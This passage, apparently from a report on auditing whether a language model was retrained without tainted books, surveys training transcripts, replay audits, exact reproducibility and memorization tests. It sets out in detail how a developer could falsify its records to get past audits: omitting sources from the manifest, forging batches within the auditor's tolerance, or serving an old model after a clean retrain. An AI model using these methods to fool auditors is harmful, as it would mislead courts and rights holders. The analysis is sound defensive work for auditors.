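The developer computes in higher precision than the final weights need, for example with 64-bit numbers for a 32-bit model, and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits, so rounding removes most of them. Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. If the permitted numbers are 0.2 and 0.3, the developer's GPU might compute 0.2501 and round up to 0.3, while the auditor's computes 0.2499 and rounds down to 0.2. Rounding has then increased the difference from 0.0002 to 0.1, and it will grow further over the following steps.

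The developer therefore records whether it rounded up or down. When the auditor's GPU computes 0.2499, the auditor reads "up" in the log and also gets 0.3. But copying the direction can give the wrong result when a value is very close to a permitted number. If the developer's GPU computes 0.3001 and rounds down to 0.3, and the auditor's computes 0.2999, copying "down" would give 0.2. So the developer records "ignore" for values within a set threshold of a permitted number, and the auditor rounds those normally.

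Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on three Nvidia GPU models, in every combination of developer and auditor. They trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned a 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The auditor's weights matched the developer's exactly in every combination. Without the log, training in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding did not achieve this. The team also had to replace the random number generator in GPT-2's training program, because for lists of more than 40,960 numbers, the same seed did not give identical results on all the GPUs they checked.

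A training step for GPT-2 took 8 seconds normally, 11 seconds for the developer using this method and 13.5 seconds for the auditor. Storage is a bigger problem. Each GPT-2 step used only 512 tokens, but its log took up about 20 megabytes even after compression. At the same rate per token, the hypothetical run would produce nearly 80 petabytes of logs, and a model with 7 billion weights would need more per token than GPT-2. The auditor needed only about 20 of the roughly 90 million decisions recorded in each step, so almost all of this storage is wasted. The developer could avoid keeping the full log by waiting until an auditor asks for a segment, then repeating it on its own type of GPU and recording the decisions.

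Arun and colleagues object that differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra digits, although they did in these tests. They also criticise the size of the logs, but attribute the figure to the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. The tests used a model less than a tenth that size, which makes their criticism stronger.

A dishonest developer could also choose rounding directions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues reply that this would only let the developer choose among models trained on the declared data, and that very few rounding decisions are close enough to matter. This is reassuring in a dispute about tainted books.

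If the auditor's final weights differ from the developer's, the method also identifies where the two runs first diverged. Each side puts the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree. They compare the roots, then follow the differing branches down to the first checkpoint that doesn't match. With 500 checkpoints, this takes about nine comparisons. A judge's expert then need only repeat the segment leading to that checkpoint to see who is right. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to one operation within one step, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. Both methods require the auditor to repeat the whole run first, unless the dispute already concerns a particular segment.

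### What open training runs provide

A few developers publish far more about their training than a court is likely to get from a commercial company. Donaghy and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo, Marin and Apertus as language models whose makers released the data and the training recipe along with the weights. An outsider with enough computing power could use these to train a similar model, but would end up with slightly different weights. To get the same bits, the outsider would need all of the following:

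- the token shards, or the documents with the exact tokenizer and processing code
- the starting weights, or the seed and the generator that produced them
- the order of the data, including which sequences went into each batch
- the training code, with the version of every library and the compiler settings
- the type, number and layout of the GPUs, unless the program gives the same bits on any hardware
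- the complete state of the run at each checkpoint
- a record of every restart, skipped step and change of settings

Published checkpoints often omit part of the training state. Adam, a common optimizer, computes weight updates using two running averages for every weight, and a replay that starts without them will diverge from the original run at the first step. With the number formats used in *OPEN-1B*, the hypothetical model's weights would take up 14 gigabytes and the averages another 56, so 500 complete checkpoints would take up 35 terabytes.

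An exact replay also requires a list of the interventions made during training. *OPEN-1B*'s training program skipped ten steps because the gradients had become unusually large, and a replay that carried out those steps would not match the original run.

Exact repeats have so far covered much less than a full language model run. Engineering problems interrupted *OPEN-1B* six times, and after each restart Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from before the interruption. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so these comparisons presumably covered less than 1% of the run. They report no repeat by an outsider. They also reproduced the published scores of a released OLMo 2 checkpoint wherever the test formats were the same, but this repeated only the testing. Srivastava and colleagues matched complete runs, but on models less than a fiftieth the size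 of the hypothetical model.

Even detailed documentation can be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found an error in the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped that would have led an outsider to repeat the run on the wrong version of the dataset.

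## Checking a training log by replaying parts of it

Most developers already log their training runs, because engineers need the log to restart after a crash or to find out what went wrong. A typical log contains the configuration (such as the model's size and the step size), the code version, checkpoints, and a curve of the loss, which is the model's average prediction error. Some logs also record the order of the data.

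An outsider can test very little of a training log, because a developer can write down any series of numbers as a loss curve. To turn the log into a training transcript, the developer must add the exact contents of each batch and the complete state of the run at each checkpoint. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), that state includes the optimizer's running averages, the position in the step-size schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data.

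The developer should also make later changes to the log detectable. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a ledger for this purpose. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the model's scores on a validation set (text kept out of training) and a hash of the weights. It then computes

hₜ = SHA-256(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

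Each hash depends on all the earlier entries, so changing one entry changes every hash after it. The auditor checks that the document identifiers match the committed dataset, that the chain of hashes is intact, that the first and last weights are the expected ones, and that the recorded figures are consistent with one another. None of these checks repeats any training, so a developer could train on the books, write the identifiers of clean documents next to the hashes of the resulting weights, and pass all four. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to audit fine-tuning, therefore treats the integrity of the stored records and the correctness of the computation as separate properties. It checks the computation by rerunning parts of it.

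### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that most later ones build on. It was meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief has the final weights but not the intermediate states of training, and it is difficult to invent a believable series of them. The owner therefore records the weights at every k-th step, the items in each batch, a hash of those items, and the settings. The owner then encrypts the record for the auditor, signs it and has it timestamped. The owner can keep the data private at first and later reveal only the items the auditor asks for, which must match the recorded hashes.

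The auditor first checks the starting weights. If the owner says they were random, the auditor uses a statistical test to compare each layer with the distribution the owner declared. If they came from an earlier model, the owner must supply a proof for that model too.

Next, the auditor measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, picks the largest moves in each pass through the data, and replays them. A replay from the recorded weights Wₜ ends at W′ₜ₊ₖ, and the segment passes if

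‖W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

where the bars denote distance and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences. In a plain-language account, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), the researchers put δ at about a hundredth of the average distance between two models trained independently on the same data. They found that replaying the one or two largest moves per pass was enough to expose the forgeries they tried.

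Choosing the largest weight changes to replay makes much less sense in a retraining dispute than against a thief, whose invented path to the stolen weights probably contains a big jump. The hypothetical developer has really done all the computing, so its path needs no jumps, and it only has to leave the books out of the log. Because its run makes a single pass through the data, the auditor would replay one or two of 500 segments. A developer that knew this could use the books late in the run, when the steps are small.

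*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust for training data, nevertheless proposes using proof-of-learning to verify that a developer trained on no other dataset. It acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to reveal their transcripts.

### From proving work to proving data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address how to verify what data produced a given set of weights, which is what a court would ask. Proof-of-learning only has to stop cheats who do less computing than the original training took, but Choi and colleagues wanted a protocol that also stops cheats who do more. It should, with high probability, accept an honest training transcript and reject a false one. They say they can't prove this for every possible attack, so they test known attacks instead.

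A developer might train on less data than it declared (subtraction) or on more (addition). It might present checkpoints from two different runs as one run (gluing). It might also invent a different dataset that appears to lead to the same weights. A developer trying to hide that it trained on the books would most likely use addition.

To compare a replay with the record, Choi and colleagues use a normalized reproduction error:

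e = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment i, and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result from replaying it. The denominator is the average of the distances the weights moved in the recorded run and in the replay. If the weights moved 10 units and the replay ended 0.1 units from the recorded checkpoint, e would be about 0.01. Dividing by the distance moved lets the auditor compare segments in which the weights moved a long way with segments in which they hardly moved. A segment passes if e is below a chosen threshold.

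Replay is practical for only a few segments, so the protocol also includes a cheaper test that covers all of them. It relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a document d and weights W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = (average loss on validation documents) − (loss on d)

and the auditor looks at how much the score rose during the segment:

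ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

In Choi and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, a segment's documents scored highest, on average, at the checkpoint right after that segment, and their scores then gradually fell. The effect was clearer in larger models, the largest of which had 1 billion weights, and weaker towards the end of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues' order test relies on the same effect in models with up to 12 billion weights.

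If the developer invented a checkpoint, the scores of the documents it supposedly used won't rise. The auditor can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. To do this, the auditor finds the threshold of ΔM that only 10% of validation documents fall below. Suppose only 2% of the training documents in an honest segment fall below it. If the developer skipped half of a segment, the skipped documents would score like validation documents and the rest like training documents, so 6% of the segment's documents would fall below the threshold. Dividing 6% by 10% gives 60%, an upper estimate of the true 50%.

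### A seed computed from the dataset

Choi and colleagues would also take away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data order. The developer computes its seed from the documents d₁ to dₐ:

s = H( H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r )

where r is a 32-bit number that the developer may choose, so that it can try several runs on the same data. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and the shuffle, and an auditor who has the document hashes can recompute both. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different start and order. This makes it much harder to design documents that steer a run towards weights the developer already has, because the developer must fix the documents before it knows the weights they will meet.

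The auditor still has to check that the run followed this order. For a sample of documents from one segment, the auditor counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole corpus. If the order were false, each document would have a 50% chance of being above it, and the probability of finding 70 or more out of 100 above it would be about 0.004%.

This rule also helps with clean retraining. Taking out the 200,000 books changes the seed, which gives the new model the new starting weights and new shuffle that the tests for common ancestry require. *OPEN-1B* lacks this property because, according to Donaghy and colleagues, its shuffles depend on a chosen seed and the names of the data sources, so replacing one document with another doesn't reshuffle the rest.

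However, the seed doesn't stop a developer from adding undeclared data. The developer could compute the seed from the clean corpus, start the run correctly, and insert batches from the books between the declared ones. The rule also requires the developer to have the data before training on it. A developer that adds data in stages can compute a new seed for each stage, but the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data.

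### What the tests caught and missed

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens, which is slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each.

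One simulation of gluing switched to a second run after the ninth checkpoint. A developer might do this to hide the data the second run had used before the switch. The weights moved much further at the switch than in neighbouring segments, and the traces of earlier segments abruptly disappeared. Another simulation disguised such a jump with a series of checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones. This could make the validation loss look normal, but the invented checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the declared data. A 1% sample of the data was enough to see this.

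When the researchers skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment, the estimate from a 1% sample consistently distinguished this subtraction from honest training. Because this estimate is only an upper one, the auditor would still have to replay the segment to confirm the subtraction.

Added data was much harder to detect. The researchers secretly added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code to one segment. The memorization test showed no difference even with the 50% addition, because the auditor can only test documents it knows about, and the declared documents were all there. However, the weights moved unusually far in the altered segment, and a replay confirmed the discrepancy.

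These tests require about 1.3% of the computing used for training. The auditor measures the loss on 1% of each segment's documents at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of validation documents and of other training documents. Each of these four measurements takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. For the hypothetical run, this is equivalent to replaying fewer than seven of the 500 segments. Replaying any segments takes additional computing.

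The books would be a smaller addition than any in the experiment. Spread evenly over the run, their 20 billion tokens would add 40 million to each 4-billion-token segment, or 1%. A single book would add 0.0025% to one segment. Books also resemble ordinary web text more than computer code does. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without detection, and state that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a training set excludes specific licensed data as an unsolved problem.

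A retraining order names the tainted works, so the auditor can measure the loss on the books themselves. Choi and colleagues' auditor lacks this advantage. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind and applies them to copyrighted books, among other texts. The method splits each book into chunks, estimates whether the model trained on each one, and combines the results in a way that gives weight to a few strong signals. It can test one book, check whether a whole collection contains any training data, or pick out the suspicious books while controlling the false alarm rate. The comparison texts have to be similar to the books in other respects, or the tests produce extra errors.

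With a transcript, the auditor could run such tests at every checkpoint, not just on the finished model, and might detect a book's effect on the score soon after the model trained on it, before the effect fades. Testing 1,000 tokens from each book at all 500 checkpoints would take about 1.7% of the compute used for the run. The results could help the auditor choose which segments to replay, though the effect of a book that the model read once among 2 trillion tokens may be too small to detect. The tests might also miss a book if the developer trained on a paraphrase of it.

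### How many segments to replay

Random replay doesn't depend on the auditor guessing where the books are. If k of N segments contain undeclared data and the auditor replays s of them at random, the probability of including at least one tainted segment is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If undeclared data are in 10 of 1,000 segments and the auditor replays 100, P is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To reach 95%, the auditor has to replay about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the run. If only one segment contains undeclared data, it takes 950.

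Only replaying the segments in which the developer trained on the books can expose their use. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, and if that checkpoint already reflects the books, honest training from there will reproduce the next one.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the auditor will pick. In Xia and colleagues' design, the developer seals the whole record with a hash, and the auditor then picks segments using a number from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. Neither side can influence the choice as long as the beacon is honest and the developer can't submit several seals and keep the one that leads to the most favorable selection. The prototype instead used random numbers generated locally after the seal, which is adequate if the court trusts the auditor.

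### When a hit exposes the data

Replaying a tainted segment reveals the tainted data only if the resulting error exceeds the threshold. To hide the books, the developer therefore has to choose between putting them in a few segments, where they change the weights more, and spreading them thinly across many. The table shows these choices for the hypothetical run if the auditor replays 50 of the 500 segments.

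| What the developer hides | Addition to each tainted segment | Chance of replaying a tainted segment |
|---|---|---|
| All the books, in 10 segments | 50% | 65% |
| All the books, in 100 segments | 5% | over 99.9% |
| All the books, in every segment | 1% | 100% |
| One book, in one segment | 0.0025% | 10% |

With 50% additions, the weights would probably move unusually enough to expose the developer before any replay. If the developer instead added 1% to every segment, no segment would stand out from its neighbours, which is why Choi and colleagues' protocol includes some replays chosen at random. Each of those would cover a segment with additions, but the error might be too small to count as a mismatch.

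If a replay of a tainted segment exceeds the threshold with probability q, the chance of detection is roughly

1 − (1 − q · s/N)ᵏ

Suppose 10 of 1,000 segments are tainted and 100 are replayed. If replaying a tainted segment always exposes it, the chance of detecting at least one is 65%. If replaying exposes it with probability q, that chance falls to about 40% when q is 50%, and to about 5% when q is 5%. Even these lower figures are optimistic if all the additions are equally small, because they may then all fall below the threshold.

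Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 exceeds it, an auditor who replays 260 honest segments has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a suspicious segment several times to see whether the recorded checkpoint is a clear outlier. They also warn that a developer could shrink suspicious movements by secretly using a smaller step size than it reported. Forgers can also exploit a tolerance. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that attackers have already defeated replay-based schemes with false records.

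### What later work has changed

The biggest improvement is exact replay, because the auditor can set the threshold to zero when a run is bitwise reproducible. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. They replayed the steps on the same type of GPU with the same software, and trained only LoRA adapters, so this is still some way from replaying the full training of a model that size. For their 7-billion-weight model, deterministic training with recording took 13% to 50% longer than ordinary training, depending on sequence length. The recording itself accounted for less than 1%.

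Donaghy and colleagues criticise both proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' method for being only probabilistic. Their own exact replays remove the uncertainty about the threshold, but an auditor who replays a tenth of the segments has only a 10% chance of finding the one that contains a hidden book. Under a "no bad bytes" order, an auditor would have to replay nearly the whole run.

Xia and colleagues also tried to find altered steps with fewer replays. Their auditor ranks the steps by unusual changes in the loss and unusually large or small updates, then takes most of the sample from the top 15% and the rest at random. They tested this on 200-step runs with five altered steps. When the alteration was a step size four times too large, the auditor needed 19 samples for a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 under random sampling. When the developer had skipped the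 update, the ranking was usually worse than random sampling and needed 92 samples in two of the three runs. These sample sizes assume that the auditor knows how many steps were altered and how they rank, which a real auditor would not. Xia and colleagues didn't test undeclared data, and the developer supplies the figures used for the ranking, so it can smooth them to avoid attention.

Their prototype caught false reports. In a 100-step run on a 7-billion-weight model, the developer had falsely reported an update of size zero at step 35. The random draw included that step, the replay gave an update size of about 0.085, and the auditor's program rejected the record. Replay also exposed a false loss and a skipped update elsewhere in the run, but only when the researchers told the program which steps to check.

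Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, agree that methods based on memorization detect added data poorly. At every training step, their system computes a small fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions. It hashes the fingerprint together with the optimizer's state and the batch, and replays randomly chosen steps while the run is under way. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves the fingerprint intact must alter many weights at once, which a replay is more likely to expose. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory.

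An auditor can also check whether a particular piece of text was among the recorded data, which is what matters for a retraining order. The check relies on hashes, so it would presumably miss an edited copy. The practical version also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This is a strong assumption when the developer controls the machines and is trying to win a lawsuit.

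## How hard it is to falsify the records

A developer that controls its own machines can put false statements into any of these records. Some falsifications take a few minutes, while others could take more computing than an honest retraining.

### From a missing entry to an invented history

The easiest way to falsify the records is to leave a source out of the manifest. The hypothetical developer trains on some of the books and doesn't list them. Every check of the declared data then succeeds, because the examiner never receives the files that contain the books. Only the training transcript is likely to expose the omission, and only if the auditor replays a segment that used the books. If the developer hid a single book and used it in only one segment, an auditor who replays a tenth of the run will probably miss it. Even if the auditor replays that segment, the difference may be smaller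 than the tolerance. If the auditor does detect the book, the developer can blame a careless engineer, and that explanation may be true.

Editing an unsigned log takes a little more care, because the figures have to remain consistent. After the run, the developer might delete the entries for one data source or change a recorded setting. If an outsider received a hash of the log before the edit, comparing hashes exposes the change. A hash chain that only the developer holds gives no protection, because the developer can recompute all 500,000 hashes in seconds. The developer's own signature doesn't help either, because the developer can sign the new version. Even a hash held by an outsider doesn't reveal an entry that was false from the start, but a replay can if the auditor picks the segment that the entry describes.

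A much more expensive deception is to retrain the model cleanly and then keep serving the old one. The developer pays for the whole run and uses it only as evidence, which might make sense if the clean model turned out worse. The manifest, lineage records and transcript are all true, so even a complete replay would confirm the retraining without revealing the switch. To detect it, the auditor has to compare the weights on the servers with the final checkpoint, or query the model that customers use for traces of the old training order.

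The most elaborate falsification is forging, the researchers' term for making a false transcript of the old model's training. The transcript includes the real checkpoints, but where the old run used a tainted book, it lists clean documents that supposedly changed the weights in the same way. A corpus search can't expose this because the listed documents are clean, and a hash chain can't expose it if the developer built the chain afterwards. A replay exposes it only if the clean documents fail to reproduce the recorded step closely enough.

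Forging a transcript is a poor way to evade a retraining order, because the false transcript ends in the old model's weights. A court with the old model's hash would see that the "new" model is identical. If the developer disguised the weights with some further training, the tests for common ancestry would probably still link the two models. A forged transcript would be more useful in an earlier dispute over whether the original model had trained on the books.

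### Why weights and transcripts can't give a formal proof

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, introduced the idea of forging. Three of the four had worked on proof-of-learning, which lets a model's owner show a training record that a thief can't fabricate. They point out that this protection depends on the thief having only the final weights, but a developer that wants to hide its data has the whole record.

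Someone who stole a model would have to fake its entire training record to pass it off as their own. A developer who trained the model already has a real record, and only needs to alter the entries that show one contributor's data to hide that it was used.

In the notation of the update formula, a forged step replaces the real batch Bₜ with a clean batch B′ₜ such that

‖wₜ − η · g(wₜ, B′ₜ) − wₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε

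where wₜ and wₜ₊₁ are the recorded weights before and after the step, and ε is the auditor's tolerance. If the developer can do this for every step that used the books, the same series of weights has two valid explanations, one with the books and one without. The final weights then can't prove that the books were absent, and neither can the complete series of checkpoints.

Such batches can exist because a training step averages over many examples. Let σ² measure how widely the updates from single examples scatter around their mean. For a batch of b examples drawn at random, the probability that its update lies at least ε from the mean is at most

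σ² / (b · ε²)

If two batches both lie within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other, so each can stand in for the other at that tolerance. The probability that both lie within ε of the mean approaches 1 as the batches grow. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can forge some datasets at any tolerance above zero.

The theorem guarantees little at realistic batch sizes. If σ is ten times ε, at most 10% of batches of 1,000 examples lie too far from the mean. For the bound to guarantee a 95% chance of forging all 500,000 steps of the hypothetical run, each batch would need about a billion examples, but the run has about 490 sequences per batch. Forging might succeed with far smaller batches, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

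The proof also depends on two conditions that a court can remove. The first is that the data can be in any order, but a seed computed from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose, fixes both the order and the starting weights. The second is that rounding rules out a tolerance of zero, which is not true of a bitwise reproducible run.

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using MNIST images. For steps that had used a particular image, they searched random batches without it for the one that produced weights closest to those recorded. With 1,000 images per batch, the difference was about 10⁻⁶ in 100 trials. When they could draw on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, it was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the difference by several orders of magnitude, as the theory predicts. They tested individual steps, not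 a whole forged run, and left language models to future work.

This method would require the hypothetical developer to compute one gradient for every candidate batch, and practically every one of the 500,000 training steps used some of the books. With 400 candidates per step, forging the records would take about 400 times as many gradient computations as the training did, so honest retraining would take far less computation. If the order concerns only one book, its 13 or so sequences affect at most that many steps, and forging those would take about 1% as many gradient computations as the original run. Later researchers have also made the search more efficient. The developer therefore has a stronger incentive to forge when an order covers one book than when it covers 200,000.

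Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the process it followed, and that outsiders must be able to examine that process. They doubt that rules about the records alone would be enough, because a developer banned from changing its logs could still write a new one, and a rule against training more than once would be hard to enforce. They add that even a cryptographic proof of the computation wouldn't suffice, because the developer could rerun the computation on the forging data. An auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

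This argument concerns formal proof, but a court can decide on weaker evidence. It can accept a transcript as strong evidence if nobody knows how to forge a convincing one, much as people rely on SHA-256 without a proof that it is secure. The practical question is therefore how well forgery works against a careful auditor.

### The case for zero tolerance

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) argue that an auditor with the original seeds, software and hardware should get exactly the recorded weights, so any error suggests tampering. They therefore reject the idea that a near match counts as a forgery. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* presents conditions that can be checked efficiently at a given checkpoint. If they hold, the developer can't have obtained the recorded weights at that step from a different set of examples.

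If two different batches gave exactly the same update, some combination of the gradients of their individual examples would have to cancel out to zero. The check examines the last binary digits of the gradients. If these show that the gradients are linearly independent, no such combination exists, so the two batches cannot give exactly the same update.

The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), lists 55 checkpoints, all unforgeable: 25 of LeNet-5 on MNIST, and 25 of a small ResNet and five of a small VGG network on CIFAR-10. The check used 26-bit fixed-point numbers, whereas developers normally train with floating-point numbers, whose sums depend on the order of addition.

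The thesis also reports that differences of only 10⁻¹⁴, caused by adding numbers in a different order, made training runs diverge over five passes through the data. This is a good reason not to treat nearly equal updates as equivalent. The differences matter less when the auditor checks one step at a time, because they do not build up over many steps.

Baluta has presented the test as a way for courts to resolve artists' claims about training data "beyond reasonable doubt". It would be strong evidence for a step that an auditor had reproduced exactly, because it would rule out any other explanation drawn from the examples considered. It provides no evidence about steps the auditor didn't replay. The networks in these tests were also small. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that the proof covers only existing forging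 methods, which take their substitutes from the rest of the training set. A developer might look for substitutes elsewhere.

### How forging compares with honest rounding error

Suliman and colleagues consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available. They would allow errors as large as those of an honest repeat, and they measured whether forged steps stay within that limit.

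The researchers trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on census records, handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. Only the film review model was trained on text. It was a transformer with about 658,000 weights that judged whether a review was favourable. The researchers repeated the recorded steps ten times to find the largest error that arose without forgery, then applied the published forging methods to the same records.

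The results depended on the number format and on how much of the batch the forger had to replace. The float16 and bfloat16 formats in the table both use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

| Number format | Largest honest error | Forging error, whole batch replaced | Forging error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times the honest error | 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
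| float16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times | varies widely, from about 10 times |
| bfloat16 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times | 1 to 10 times |

In most cases, an auditor who had measured the honest error would easily notice the forgery. The exception is the last cell, where the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the training used bfloat16. The forging error there was sometimes no larger than rounding error. This case matters for language models because developers often train them in bfloat16, and a sequence from a single tainted book is only one of about 490 in the hypothetical batch.

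A forger also has to succeed every time the tainted example occurs, and Suliman and colleagues found that the success of forging varied greatly over a run. Forging worked best when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example hardly changes the weights and another well-predicted example can easily replace it. Suitable substitutes were harder to find early in training, when most examples still cause large changes.

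The hypothetical run could be harder or easier to forge than these findings suggest. A language model rarely predicts a page of an unfamiliar novel as confidently as a trained network recognises a clear handwritten digit, so a page should produce a larger update that is harder to imitate. But the run makes only one pass through the data, so the forger would have to replace each sequence once, not dozens of times. The update from each sequence also averages over thousands of tokens, which may make updates from different sequences more alike than those from different images.

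Suliman and colleagues found that the two published approaches to falsifying the records performed about equally well. One searches random batches, as Thudi and colleagues did, and the other replaces each example with its nearest neighbour in the same class, such as one handwritten 7 with another. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving that a model has unlearned data, proposes a defence against each.

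### Inventing data to match exactly

A forger could also make up new data instead of choosing from the existing corpus. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is sometimes possible. For simple fully connected networks, two different single examples never give the same gradient, but with larger batches there can be infinitely many invented batches with exactly the right gradient. They constructed a false batch of 32 digit images for a tiny network with eight hidden units, with an error of about 10⁻⁷, which is small enough to pass as rounding error.

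The invented images could also be recognized by their invalid pixel values. An image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the calculation doesn't generally produce values that fit. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a matching batch of valid images and suspect that the problem is computationally infeasible, though they haven't proved this.

Text probably restricts a forger at least as much. Each token must come from a fixed vocabulary, so the forger can't make fractional changes. The forged text would also have to read like something a person might plausibly have written, and the manifest would need a source for it. If the developer had deposited the manifest before training, the forger could use only documents already on the list. In a single-pass run, any document that replaced a book would then appear twice in the transcript, and the auditor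 could find the duplicate by counting.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, estimate how rare forging data are. They consider all the possible data points whose gradient is within ε of the gradient to be imitated, and calculate an upper bound on the volume of this set. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, and much faster once ε is small enough. For a broader class of models, the bound scales as

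ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r roughly counts the directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, reducing the tolerance by a factor of ten reduces the bound by a factor of 10 billion. Dixit and colleagues extend the result to batches, and also show that a random draw is very unlikely to hit the forging set.

The result assumes that the loss is smooth, at least almost everywhere, and that the data distribution is not concentrated on a few points. Text doesn't fit these assumptions well. There are only finitely many token sequences of a given length, and a finite set of points has no volume, so the bound doesn't determine how many documents could serve as substitutes.

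Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests on the batches. This inference goes somewhat further than the mathematics supports. Forging points are hard to find by chance because they occupy a small volume, but they don't necessarily look strange. Thudi and colleagues built their substitutes entirely from ordinary digit images, so a test of the individual images would have found nothing wrong. Dixit and colleagues also give an example of a substitute that has nearly the same gradient as the original but is far from it in the space of possible data. A search for text resembling the books would miss such a substitute.

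### What a court should guard against

According to all three replies, a strict tolerance makes forging much harder, and the experiments show that the exact value matters a lot. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who finds an honest error of 10⁻⁸ for LeNet on one type of GPU and adopts that as the tolerance. If an honest developer trained on another type, its error could reach 10⁻⁶, and the auditor would wrongly reject the record. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would avoid this, but some of the substitutes that Thudi and colleagues found for the same kind of network had errors of about that size.

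A loose tolerance also permits cruder falsifications. In some published attacks on proof-of-learning, the false record contains training steps so small that almost any data would pass. The attacker must know the tolerance in advance, and the tiny steps may look suspicious. An auditor could guard against this by measuring the honest error before seeing the developer's transcript and depositing the chosen tolerance with the court under seal. That would also stop the auditor from adjusting the tolerance later to suit one side.

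It is better to remove the need for a tolerance, which a retraining order can do by requiring deterministic training and naming the hardware in advance. Suliman and colleagues got an error of exactly zero when they repeated deterministic training on the same type of GPU, so these requirements largely settle their disagreement with Baluta and colleagues. If the auditor must use a different type of GPU, Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log serves the same purpose, since they designed it to remove the hardware differences that make forgery possible.

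None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a large language model. The hypothetical model has about 1,200 times as many weights as the largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested, and their only text model was even smaller. It is fair to tell a court that the known forgeries are usually detectable, but not that forging a language model's transcript is impossible.

A dishonest developer has little reason to forge the records of a training run when it can leave a source out of the manifest. Leaving one out takes no research and can be explained as a mistake. The auditor should therefore spend most of its effort looking for undeclared data, both by replaying segments and by comparing the manifest with records that the developer didn't prepare for the case, such as download logs, invoices from data suppliers and storage inventories.

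## Proofs and attestations produced while the model trains

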